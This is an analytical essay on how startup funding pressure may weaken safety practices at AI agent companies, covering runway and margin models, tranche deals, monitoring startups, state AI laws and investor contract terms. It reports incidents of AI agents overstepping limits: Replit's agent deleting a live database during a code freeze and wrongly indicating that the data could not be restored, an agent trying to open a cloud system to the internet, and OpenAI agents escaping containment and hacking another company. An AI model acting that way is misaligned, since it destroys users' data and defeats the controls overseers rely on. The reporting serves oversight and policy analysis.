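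The same data could show whether a shortage of cash or the pressure to grow is the main problem. Incidents per mile or per patient should rise as runway shrinks if the problem is mainly shortage, or after the money arrives and the company expands if it is mainly pressure to grow.

Serious accidents may be too rare for this to work. Suppose a startup has a 1% chance of one in a normal year, and a short runway doubles it to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

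$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

company-years, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities. There are nowhere near that many robotaxi startups. For minor incidents that affect 20% of startups in a normal year and 40% of those short of cash, about 80 company-years per group would be enough. Companies also find minor incidents easier to leave unreported, so researchers would need the original test logs, including those of startups that have since closed.

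## How AI agent startups are funded and what they have released

Agent startups would suit such a study better than robotaxi companies do, because an AI agent can make thousands of small mistakes without killing anyone, and its maker usually keeps a log of them. These startups sell software that writes code, answers customers or pays invoices with little help from people. Many of them rent the underlying model from a large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and much more is known about the developers' finances than about the startups'. The developers aren't typical startups, though. Anthropic is now publicly traded, having raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

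### What investors want to see

Investors usually ask about revenue and growth first. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, growing more than tenfold a year. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue projected over a full year. It resembles annual recurring revenue, but it can include customers who pay by use and haven't committed to anything beyond the current month. If ten companies each spend $50,000 trying a startup's agent in March, the startup can report a run rate of $6 million, even if eight of them leave in April.

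Growth can also slow when customers get more careful. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget several months into the year and has since cut its cost per 1,000 model requests by almost 34% from the peak. Uber's total spending was still rising, but more slowly. Dotan and colleagues also think OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep growing extremely fast before they list on the stock market. This is evidence of pressure on the two developers, though it comes from journalists rather than investors.

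Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Ordinary software companies often keep 70% or more because each additional customer costs them little. Margins on AI agents are usually lower because every action uses computing power. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. It calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation required a margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of at least $345 billion in 2030. A margin below 35% would make the company worth 70% to 81% less.

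Paying people to check an agent's work also lowers the startup's gross margin, which gives investors a reason to prefer agents that finish tasks on their own. Suppose a startup charges $5 a task and its agent does 100,000 tasks a month, with computing costs of $240,000. The gross margin is 52%. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each task before the agent acts, the checks cost $100,000 and the margin falls to 32%. Checking only one task in ten would raise it to 50%. Often the customer's staff do the checking instead, and the startup has to charge less or loses the sale.

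There is no standard way to count the tasks an agent finishes without a human. Bay, a Tel Aviv startup that screens the actions of other companies' agents, announced that Fortune 100 companies had tripled their use of autonomous agents with its product. Dina (2026) notes in *Bay raises $50m for AI agent security after nine months in stealth* that Bay did not name those companies or explain how it measured the increase.

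Some startups announce very large rounds with few figures. TypeSafe AI builds models that make decisions inside other software. In October 2026 it raised an $870 million Series A, led by Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Its blog post *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) says that a third of the Fortune 500 use its model and that the model has saved customers millions of dollars, but does not mention error rates, human approval or safety. The post is short and jokey, though, and the investors may well have asked about all of these in private.

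### Fast rounds and expensive computing

The most successful AI companies raise money unusually often. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, $13 billion that September at $183 billion, and $30 billion the following February at $380 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its valuation rose about sixfold in less than a year. Bay raised a $13 million seed round and a $37 million Series A before it was a year old, whereas the median startup takes 1.9 years to go from seed to Series A. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, raised billions of dollars in September 2026.

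These are the rounds that made the news, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary agent startups are funded. TypeSafe's valuation is more than 100 times the 2025 median for a Series A, and its round was about 2% of all the Series A money American startups raised in the first ten months of 2026.

Most AI companies still go more than a year between rounds, and computing costs can make that wait hard to survive. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. If a company spends *c* on computing for each dollar of revenue, its runway in months is

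$$\frac{\text{cash}}{F-(1-c)R}$$

where *R* is monthly revenue and *F* is monthly spending on everything else. The table applies Anthropic's two ratios to a small startup with $12 million in cash and other spending of $0.8 million a month.

| Computing cost | Runway with $0.2 million of monthly revenue | Runway with $0.4 million of monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 251% of revenue | 10.9 months | 8.5 months |
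| 48% of revenue | 17.2 months | 20.3 months |

At the higher ratio, doubling sales shortens the startup's runway. The startup would meet its growth target but, if raising money takes six months, would have to start fundraising almost immediately. The 251% figure is probably too high for most agent startups, because Anthropic also has to train its models. Still, any startup that sells its agent for less than it spends on the computing to run it has the same problem.

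Safety checks also use computing power. Suppose the startup adds a second model that reviews every action, and this raises its computing costs by a tenth. With $0.4 million of monthly revenue, the review shortens the runway by less than three weeks at either ratio. At the lower ratio, it also cuts the gross margin from 52% to about 47%, assuming computing is the only direct cost. An investor comparing margins might mind that drop more than the founder would mind the shorter runway.

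Large developers have more ways to pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could absorb its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which came after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. That is almost seven times what it held in June, so most of the money has to come from future revenue or new investors. These contracts could pressure Anthropic to grow even if it never had to raise another round.

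Anthropic can put off paying up to $42 billion in chip rent because Broadcom agreed to accept loan notes instead of cash, with 9% interest added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This works much like venture debt, but few agent startups could borrow on similar terms.

### What went wrong at Replit and OpenAI

Replit is a startup whose product lets people build software by describing it. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, who was trying the product over 12 days. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The agent's messages indicated that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

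Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV. Replit had lacked a safeguard separating the agent's development database from the live one, and Lemkin's freeze was evidently only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit started separating the databases automatically that weekend. It also promised a refund, an investigation, better tools for undoing changes and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The Stack reported Masad's point that customers could already restore backups with one click, but this was little help to Lemkin because the agent had indicated otherwise.

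Less than two months later, Replit announced a $250 million funding round. There is no documented link between that round and the missing separation. Replit may have been in a hurry to grow, or its engineers may not have expected an agent to ignore an instruction. The incident doesn't seem to have deterred investors, perhaps because Replit fixed the problem quickly and Lemkin got his data back.

Bay's founders tell a similar story about an agent they used before they started the company. While trying to finish a test, the agent attempted to open a cloud system to the public internet. Nobody had hacked it, and it had legitimate permission to make the change, but nothing checked the action itself. Bay now sells such a check. The nearest funding event, Bay's seed round, came after the incident, so it can't have caused it. The story is also part of Bay's sales pitch, and no outsider seems to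 have confirmed it.

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened at OpenAI, which is far too big to represent startups. Around the start of August, OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked another company, according to *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (Dina, 2026). The victim was apparently Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack, according to a Reuters report linked in *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents* (Metinko, 2026). So OpenAI did not contain the agents well enough, and it either missed the earlier probing or did too little about it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, presumably at least partly in response.

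By coincidence, OpenAI received the last $21.3 billion of a large investment from Amazon within days of the hack. Amazon had promised the money in February, and there is no evidence that the payment affected how OpenAI contained its agents. A dataset that recorded only dates would still show an accident next to a funding event.

OpenAI had another failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access, which the company describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI has since cut off live internet access while it trains its most advanced models, and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Amazon payment was again the nearest known funding event, about seven weeks earlier, and again there is no documented link between the payment and the failure.

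None of these four cases shows that a funding deadline caused a safety failure. They also can't show that deadlines are harmless, because startups may have kept other incidents quiet.

### Billions of dollars with conditions

The largest AI developers also receive money in tranches, and the published conditions are about their business. The table covers three deals.

| Deal | Money that depended on a condition | Known condition | What happened |
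|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and co-investors in OpenAI, March 2025 | $20 billion of $40 billion | Reorganise OpenAI's for-profit arm by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances | Paid in full by December 2025 |
| Amazon in OpenAI, February 2026 | $35 billion of $50 billion | A stock market listing or an undisclosed event | Paid in full by the end of July 2026 |
| Google in Anthropic, April 2026 | $30 billion of $40 billion | Revenue targets, with the figures withheld | Terms still in place when Anthropic filed to list in October 2026 |

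SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the first deal, in which investors would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not changed how its for-profit arm divided its profits. SoftBank lists no condition about safety. OpenAI made the change to its profit division, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

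With half the money at stake, the deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish its reorganisation on time, but no direct reason to release a model early. In that respect it was safer than SoftBank's contract with Cruise, which tied payment to having cars ready to run without a driver.

Amazon's deal is harder to judge because the companies blacked out the definition of a "Mandatory Funding Event" in the public filings. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon had to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI filed to list, or within five business days of such an event. According to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, The Information reported before the companies signed that the money might depend on OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

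OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to play this down, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His answer doesn't rule out a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI. Such a condition would reward OpenAI for building a more powerful system whether or not it was safe, unless the undisclosed definition of AGI includes a safety requirement. Nothing reported about the deal suggests that it does.

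Amazon was free to buy the shares before OpenAI met either condition, and it did. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the final $21.3 billion in July, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated a contract with Microsoft that had restricted its use of Amazon's cloud, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. An investor that also wants to sell computing power has reasons to pay that an ordinary venture fund doesn't have.

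Google's deal is closest to ordinary startup milestone funding. Google invested $10 billion at once and promised $30 billion more if Anthropic met "performance targets", according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Contracts Anthropic published in October show that Google can tie this money to revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the amounts. Amazon's payments under its own agreement to fund Anthropic depend on units of computing capacity.

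A revenue target could make Anthropic release a product sooner or loosen a restriction that customers dislike. It is unknown whether Anthropic has done either. Missing the target would not have left it short of cash, because it could raise money elsewhere, as its November listing showed.

### Signs of caution

Investors are also funding safeguards. Besides Bay's $50 million, Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026 to secure agents inside companies' systems, and Raindrop raised a $35 million Series A in September to monitor agents. Together, the three companies raised $210 million, about a quarter of what TypeSafe raised in one round. SoftBank, one of Zenity's backers, also funds OpenAI, which builds agents.

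This money creates companies that profit from finding dangerous behaviour. A startup that can't afford to build its own monitoring can now buy it, and Bay says its product takes less than five minutes to install. The software checks each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. It could in principle have stopped an agent from deleting a live database.

But monitoring companies have growth targets too. Bay advertised that its customers had tripled their use of autonomous agents, so it is partly selling the confidence to give agents more freedom. If customers run three times as many agents and the monitoring misses one dangerous action in ten, they should still have far fewer accidents than before, but if it misses half, they would have more. Bay has not published a figure that would show which case is closer.

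Business customers can push startups in the same direction as these investors. Large companies often ask for a security review before they buy software, so a startup that needs their revenue for its next round has to pass one. Bay says it has dozens of business customers, including Micron, Peloton and Wix, though Micron isn't an entirely independent judge because its venture arm also invested in Bay. Yuval Zacharia, Bay's chief executive, describes customers whose leaders have ordered them to use AI throughout the company by the end of the year. A customer with that deadline may ask for a security review but be too rushed to read it carefully.

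Security has also become cheaper. Jean-Denis Greze, a co-founder of the AI assistant startup Town, told Dotan and colleagues that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile, but no longer does. Modal, which provides computing for AI, uses AI models in place of some of its expensive outside security consultants. These tools mainly look for weaknesses hackers could exploit. They might not catch an agent that does harm using permissions it is supposed to have, like the one in the story Bay's founders tell.

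The strongest evidence of caution comes from OpenAI. After its research model got onto the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It now also requires a safety case, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and Google at the time, so even an 11-day pause could have put it at a disadvantage.

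OpenAI could withstand the pause in training and evaluation. Amazon had paid its $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and the company did not expect to start listing its shares until 2027. It had also released a major model, Astra, at the beginning of September, and it could go on selling its existing models during the pause. A startup that rents its model from OpenAI has no training to pause, so if its agent turned out to be dangerous, it would have to restrict the agent or withdraw it from customers. It would then lose revenue it was counting on to raise its next round.

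## What the earlier cases predict for AI agent startups

Agent startups most resemble the financial companies in the earlier cases. They sell software, can add customers quickly and can repair many of their mistakes with money. But agent startups usually don't need a licence, and paying people to check their agents can cost more than everything else they spend on serving customers.

| Feature | Vehicles | Medical products | Financial services | AI agents |
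|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is the harm? | Obvious at the scene of a crash | Often hidden, because a wrong test result looks like a right one | Hidden for years at Monzo, sudden at Synapse | Obvious if an agent deletes a database, hidden if it enters wrong figures |
| Who bears it? | Pedestrians and other road users | Patients | Customers, and fraud victims at other banks | Mostly business customers, sometimes strangers |
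| Is a licence needed? | Permits in California, weaker oversight in Arizona | Approval for drugs, clearance for most devices | To open, but not to grow | Usually not |
| How costly is human supervision? | One or two people per car | A doctor's time, on top of any trials | Modest wages, plus lost sign-ups | Up to half of revenue in the example below |
| How easily can the company undo a release? | It can ground the fleet, but not undo an injury | It can recall a device, but patients may have acted on the results | It can repay customers if it has the money | It can restrict the agent quickly, but needs backups to restore data |
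| How short is the funding cycle? | 20 months from Starsky's Series A to its failed round | About two years, or one phase of a drug trial | Five months between two rounds at Zenefits | About 1.4 years for the median AI company, a few months for the most successful |

Some of these differences should make agent startups more careful. The people they harm are mostly paying customers, who can complain, demand compensation or, unlike a pedestrian, cancel their contract. Agents also make mistakes often. A founder whose agent destroys something every week can't gamble on avoiding an accident, as the founder in the earlier launch example could.

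On the other hand, an agent startup doesn't need a regulator's approval to remove its human checks. It can remove them for every customer at once with a software update, and restore them just as easily. Being able to restore them makes an early release without checks more defensible, but it probably also makes founders more willing to try one.

### Dropping human approval

Suppose a startup's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, such as paying invoices and updating records. A person must approve each action before it runs, which costs $0.50 per action, or $50,000 a month. Approval cuts the number of destructive errors from five a month to one. Each error costs a customer $20,000, so approval prevents $80,000 of customer losses a month, $30,000 more than it costs.

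However, if contracts leave the startup with only a quarter of the losses, approval saves it $20,000 a month, which is less than approval costs.

| Per month | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of approval | $50,000 | $0 |
| Other direct costs | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Gross margin | 20% | 70% |
| Startup's share of error losses | $5,000 | $25,000 |
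| Left for the startup | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Customers' share of error losses | $15,000 | $75,000 |

Dropping approval makes the startup $30,000 a month better off and its customers $60,000 worse off. The startup would keep approval out of self-interest only if it had to cover more than 62.5% of the losses ($50,000 divided by $80,000).

An upcoming funding round makes dropping approval more tempting. Doing so raises annual gross profit from $240,000 to $840,000, if the startup doesn't count compensation as a direct cost. An investor who pays ten times gross profit would value the company $6 million higher. A founder who dropped approval three months before meeting investors would by then have saved $150,000 on approval and paid only $60,000 in extra compensation.

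But there would also have been 12 extra destructive errors, and an investor who called a few customers would probably hear about some of them. Customers have good reason to object, since without approval the agent's errors cost them $100,000 a month in total, as much as the startup earns. If they understood this, they would pay up to $60,000 a month more to keep approval, and the startup would need only $30,000 more to agree. Any increase between those amounts would leave both sides better off. So approval is at risk mainly when customers underestimate the error rate, when they can't tell whether anyone is checking, or when the losses fall on someone else.

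The startup could also keep approval for only the riskiest actions. Suppose checking one action in ten would prevent three of the four errors. This would cost $5,000 a month and save the startup $15,000, so a founder who covers only a quarter of the losses would still choose it. The gross margin would be 65%. A robotaxi company has less room for compromise, because a car either has a safety driver or doesn't.

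### Why competition might make agents safer

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, concludes that competition does not necessarily make this worse, even if a startup that pays for approval has to charge more than a rival that doesn't. In Tsoy's model, a provider rents out an AI model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell.

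Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. A firm's cost per sale is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* the amount the provider collects. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, *b* measures how much accidents add when training is poor, and *β* how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than its own. If a firm does any safety work itself, it brings the total, *k* + *n*^*ρ*, up to

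$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where *λ* is the price of data and *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises.

Competition makes *A* larger for each firm than for the industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes from rivals increase its own profit but add little to the industry's total. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), *A* is 2.3 times as large for a single firm as for the industry. If *β* is 1, each firm then chooses a safety level 53% above the one that would maximise the industry's profit. The best level for firms and consumers together is slightly higher, at 58% above the profit-maximising level for the industry.

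In Tsoy's model, accidents cost a firm money, as safety work does, so a firm that cuts too much safety work becomes less competitive. The simple prediction that firms will cut safety to undercut their rivals leaves out the cost of accidents. Tsoy's result holds only if the firm pays for its accidents. If contracts pass three quarters of that cost to customers who don't react, *b* falls to a quarter of its value, and with *β* at 1 the firm chooses half the safety level.

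More competition can also reduce safety in the model. With the same assumptions, going from two firms to ten lowers the safety level each firm chooses by about a third, because each earns less and so gains less from preventing accidents. The level that would maximise the industry's profit falls even further, so the firms still choose more safety than that.

The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety work, because the work helps every firm but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. For example, if it charges flat subscriptions, captures half of each firm's gain, and *ρ* is 0.5, it collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms do some safety work themselves, they make up the difference and their products are no less safe, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.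 If the firms rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall remains and their products are less safe.

A startup with four months of cash might not be able to fill it either. Tsoy's firms have no investors, no runway and no deadline, so the model can't show what happens when safety work would benefit a firm only after its money runs out. It also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI won't enable one of them to drive the others out of business, although venture investors hope for roughly that outcome. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and doesn't test the model on data. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition always leads to corner-cutting, but it doesn't reliably predict what a startup will do when it is about to raise money.

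The model also suggests that making the provider share the firms' existing liability would change only the fees, because the provider would charge more to cover it. Additional liability would increase safety work if that work could prevent most accidents. Otherwise it might mainly reduce profits, leaving companies with less reason to invest. A legal minimum never reduces total safety work in the model, though a very strict one could lead companies to give up on AI.

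### Which laws exempt small companies

Few agent startups face such a minimum under the American laws on catastrophic AI risks. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and all three use the same thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will also require them to have an outside audit every year from 2028. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

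The startup in the approval example earns $1.2 million a year, so its revenue would have to grow more than 400-fold to reach the threshold. It also isn't a developer under these laws if it rents its model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job, counts towards the computing threshold. But the Californian law covers only developers that use, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a startup that makes small changes to someone else's model seems to be exempt.

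Most of California's requirements apply only to companies above both the revenue and computing thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with less revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. These incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent destroyed $20,000 worth of a customer's data, the damage would be far too small to qualify.

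California's legislators exempted small companies by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million, which they did to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis says they raised it to $500 million to meet objections to the bill. The legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Some critics worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the law's thresholds, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* This concern applies to model developers, since most agent startups are far below the thresholds. The computing threshold will probably cover many more models in the future. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027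 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today.

Colorado takes a different approach. Its law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, has no exemption for small businesses that use these systems, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare and a few other important matters, and it protects job applicants. If an employer uses a startup's agent to screen applicants, the startup has to document the agent's known limitations. The employer has to tell applicants about the agent and offer rejected applicants a human review where this is commercially reasonable. That review comes after the decision, so the law doesn't stop a startup from dropping human approval beforehand.

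The law could still change the founder's calculation, because it divides liability for discrimination according to fault. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that this will encourage testing, since companies can't use indemnity clauses to pass on their share of the liability. The startup might have to cover much more than a quarter of the losses from discrimination by a hiring agent, but the law would make no difference for an agent that pays invoices.

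Congress could override some of these state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft bill that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Colorado's law might survive because it mainly covers how companies use AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that members of Congress have become more willing to regulate AI development but may not act quickly. For the next few years, customers and investors will probably influence most agent startups more than safety regulators will.

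### Five predictions

The probabilities here are rough judgements based on a small number of cases. Testing the predictions would require records from several dozen agent startups up to the end of 2028, showing when each changed its approval rules, had incidents and raised money.

Most startups will limit human approval to their agents' riskiest actions before they consider dropping it entirely (75%). In the approval example, this gives the founder most of the margin and prevents most of the errors. The probability shouldn't be much higher, because better models will make approval less valuable and automatic checks may replace people sooner than expected. The prediction would be wrong if most startups whose agents can send large payments or delete live data go straight from requiring approval for every action to requiring it for none.

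Startups will loosen approval more often in the six months before a funding round than in the six months after it (60% likely), because a better margin helps a founder most just before investors look at it. However, Monzo dropped its address check when money was easy to raise, and Uber's self-driving unit removed its second operator to run more cars. If growth is the stronger motive at agent startups too, they may loosen approval soon after a round, when they have money to expand. New model releases could also affect when startups loosen approval, so a fair test would compare startups that use the same model but raise money at different times. The prediction would be wrong if startups loosened approval at least as often after a round as before it.

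The most exposed startups will be those whose agents can hurt people other than the startup's customers, such as job applicants or people who owe money (75%). An employer may never learn that an agent wrongly rejected a good applicant, and so has no reason to complain to the startup. Thin margins and little cash should increase the risk, but the evidence from earlier cases is much less consistent on cash. The prediction would be wrong if the rate of serious errors per million actions were no higher at these startups than at startups with similar tasks whose errors hurt only paying customers. To test this, researchers would have to check a sample of the agents' decisions themselves rather than count complaints, because many of the victims won't know that an agent was involved.

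Startups will probably take longer to disclose incidents while they are raising money, unless a customer has already made them public (70% likely). Zenefits played down its licensing problem to investors just before its Series C. The state laws on catastrophic risks won't require most agent startups to report ordinary errors, so founders will largely decide when to disclose them. Replit responded quickly after its agent deleted a customer's database, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because the customer had already announced the problem. A test should therefore compare the date a startup logged an incident with the date it told customers. The prediction would be wrong if these delays were not longer during fundraising than at other times.

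Startups that depend on a few large customers will keep human approval for longer than those with many small ones (60% likely). A large company can insist on compensation for errors, which would give the startup a reason to keep approval. But large customers can also add to the pressure, as Walgreens did at Theranos, and a customer rushing to automate might ask an agent startup to remove approval steps. The prediction would be wrong if startups that had signed their first large customer loosened approval as often as similar startups that hadn't.

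## Contract terms and board powers that investors can use

Founders have the most reason to answer awkward questions before they get the money, while investors are doing due diligence (checking the company before committing to it). Investors could also use this time to find out how the company handles safety risks, and then write safety terms into the contract.

### Checking safety before the deal

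Ordinary due diligence barely touches on safety, and an investor could complete it without asking how often the product goes wrong. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes early-round checks on who owns the shares, what incentives founders and key staff have, and whether the company owns its intellectual property. Later rounds add checks on the accounts, the product, the market and possible legal claims.

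The raw incident log is probably the most useful thing for an investor to request. It should include minor incidents, because a small startup may not have had a serious one yet. The investor should also see the results of failed tests and find out who can stop a release. If that person has never stopped or delayed one, they may not be able to use that power in practice.

The founder may leave things out, as Zenefits did when an investor asked about its licences, so the investor needs a second source, such as customers. If customers report ten incidents and only six are in the company's log, the log contains about 60% of all incidents, assuming those ten are typical. If the log has 30 entries, there were about 50 incidents in total. Former employees are also a good source, since some staff at Theranos and TuSimple had objected long before outsiders heard of any problem.

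This work would not cost much. A specialist who spent 20 hours on it at $400 an hour would charge $8,000, or 0.08% of a $10 million deal. Finding the time is harder. In a survey of nearly 900 venture investors that Aran and Packin cite, the average deal took 83 days, 118 hours of work and ten calls to references. Investors move much faster when money is plentiful. The hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes finished its due diligence within days, and other investors cut back on reference calls and background checks.

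A fund that asks for three more weeks to check a company may lose the deal and get a reputation for being slow. Many funds therefore rely on what Aran and Packin call "proxy due diligence", trusting a company because other well-known investors have already backed it. This can suit a fund with stakes in dozens of companies, but it fails if the other investors didn't check either. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised more than $2 billion from prominent investors although it lacked proper bookkeeping and controls to protect customers' money.

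Founders can also choose a less demanding investor. Investors can reduce this risk by doing the safety checks after both sides have signed a term sheet (the outline of the deal), when they already do their more detailed checks. By then, the founder would lose time by starting again with another investor.

Many investors would struggle to understand the answers. Only 14% of 56 venture professionals rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27% thought their firm had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Nearly three quarters expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. The survey's organiser, Reframe Venture, offers training and a Responsible AI Due Diligence Tool, so it has an interest in finding a skills gap. Still, investors have little reason to underrate their own firms. Reframe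 reports growing interest in the tool, but there is no public evidence that the tool has changed an investment decision.

### Promises, spending and vetoes

An investor can ask the company for warranties, which are promises in the contract that certain facts are true. The model contracts from NVCA and its British counterpart, BVCA, now include some about AI. The law firm Orrick, which helped to draft the British version, compares them in *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026). The American warranties mostly cover whether the company uses generative AI tools legally and still owns what it makes with them. The British ones cover all AI and address safety much more directly, since the company must promise that its AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm, and that it has documents and policies to show how it governs them.

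A broken warranty entitles the investor to compensation but doesn't help a stranger injured by the product. It may not help the investor much either. The American model contract no longer expects founders to make personal promises after the seed round, with a few exceptions, according to JD Supra's *Summary of Significant Change*. The investor would therefore be claiming money from a company it partly owns. Warranties are probably more useful before signing, because a founder who can't honestly make the promise has to disclose the problem.

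The contract can also control what the company does later. The table separates terms already in use from proposals, whose wording is illustrative.

| Term | Example | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI warranty | The company's AI does not cause harm | In the British model contract, open to negotiation | Compensates investors, not victims |
| Information right | The company reports serious incidents within five days | Common for accounts, a proposal for incidents | The company decides what is serious |
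| Spending commitment | The company spends at least $0.1 million a month on safety | Proposal | The founder can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |
| Veto | An independent director must agree before the company removes a human supervisor | Common for share issues and sales, a proposal for releases | The director may know too little to object |

A spending commitment should come with extra money. In the earlier runway example, an investor who wants the safety team without shortening the runway has to invest another $1.5 million.

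A veto over releases helps only if its holder would use it. Venture investors often want more risk than founders do, so an investor with a veto might never say no, or might use it to bargain for better terms. An independent director or the head of safety would be a better choice. According to JD Supra, a Delaware court ruled in 2015 that a requirement for a particular director's approval is valid only if it is in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter), so a promise in a side agreement would not be enough.

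### What is wrong with milestone clauses

Payments in tranches are common in medicine. The law firm Cooley reports that 13 of its 41 life sciences deals (31.7%) used them in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven of 25 (28%) in the second. With so few deals, the increase could easily be chance. Outside medicine, Amazon has made up to $20 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on commercial milestones, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company*.

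Some lawyers advise against clauses that tie funding to milestones. National Law Review's *What Entrepreneurs Need to Know About Milestone Financing* warns that the two sides often sign because each understands the milestone differently. For example, a clause that pays when the company releases its first product may not specify how flawed the product can be and still count. If the business changes, a milestone can also become a bad target that the company must still pursue because it needs the money. The article recommends near-term milestones that are very precisely defined.

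Tying funding to a precise condition can make safety worse. For example, paying a company once its car drives with an empty driver's seat rewards it for removing the driver, whether or not the car is safe. A near deadline also leaves the company less time for testing. Amazon's promise to buy more OpenAI shares would have lasted until the end of 2028, almost three years after the deal, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, but a small startup can rarely get that much time.

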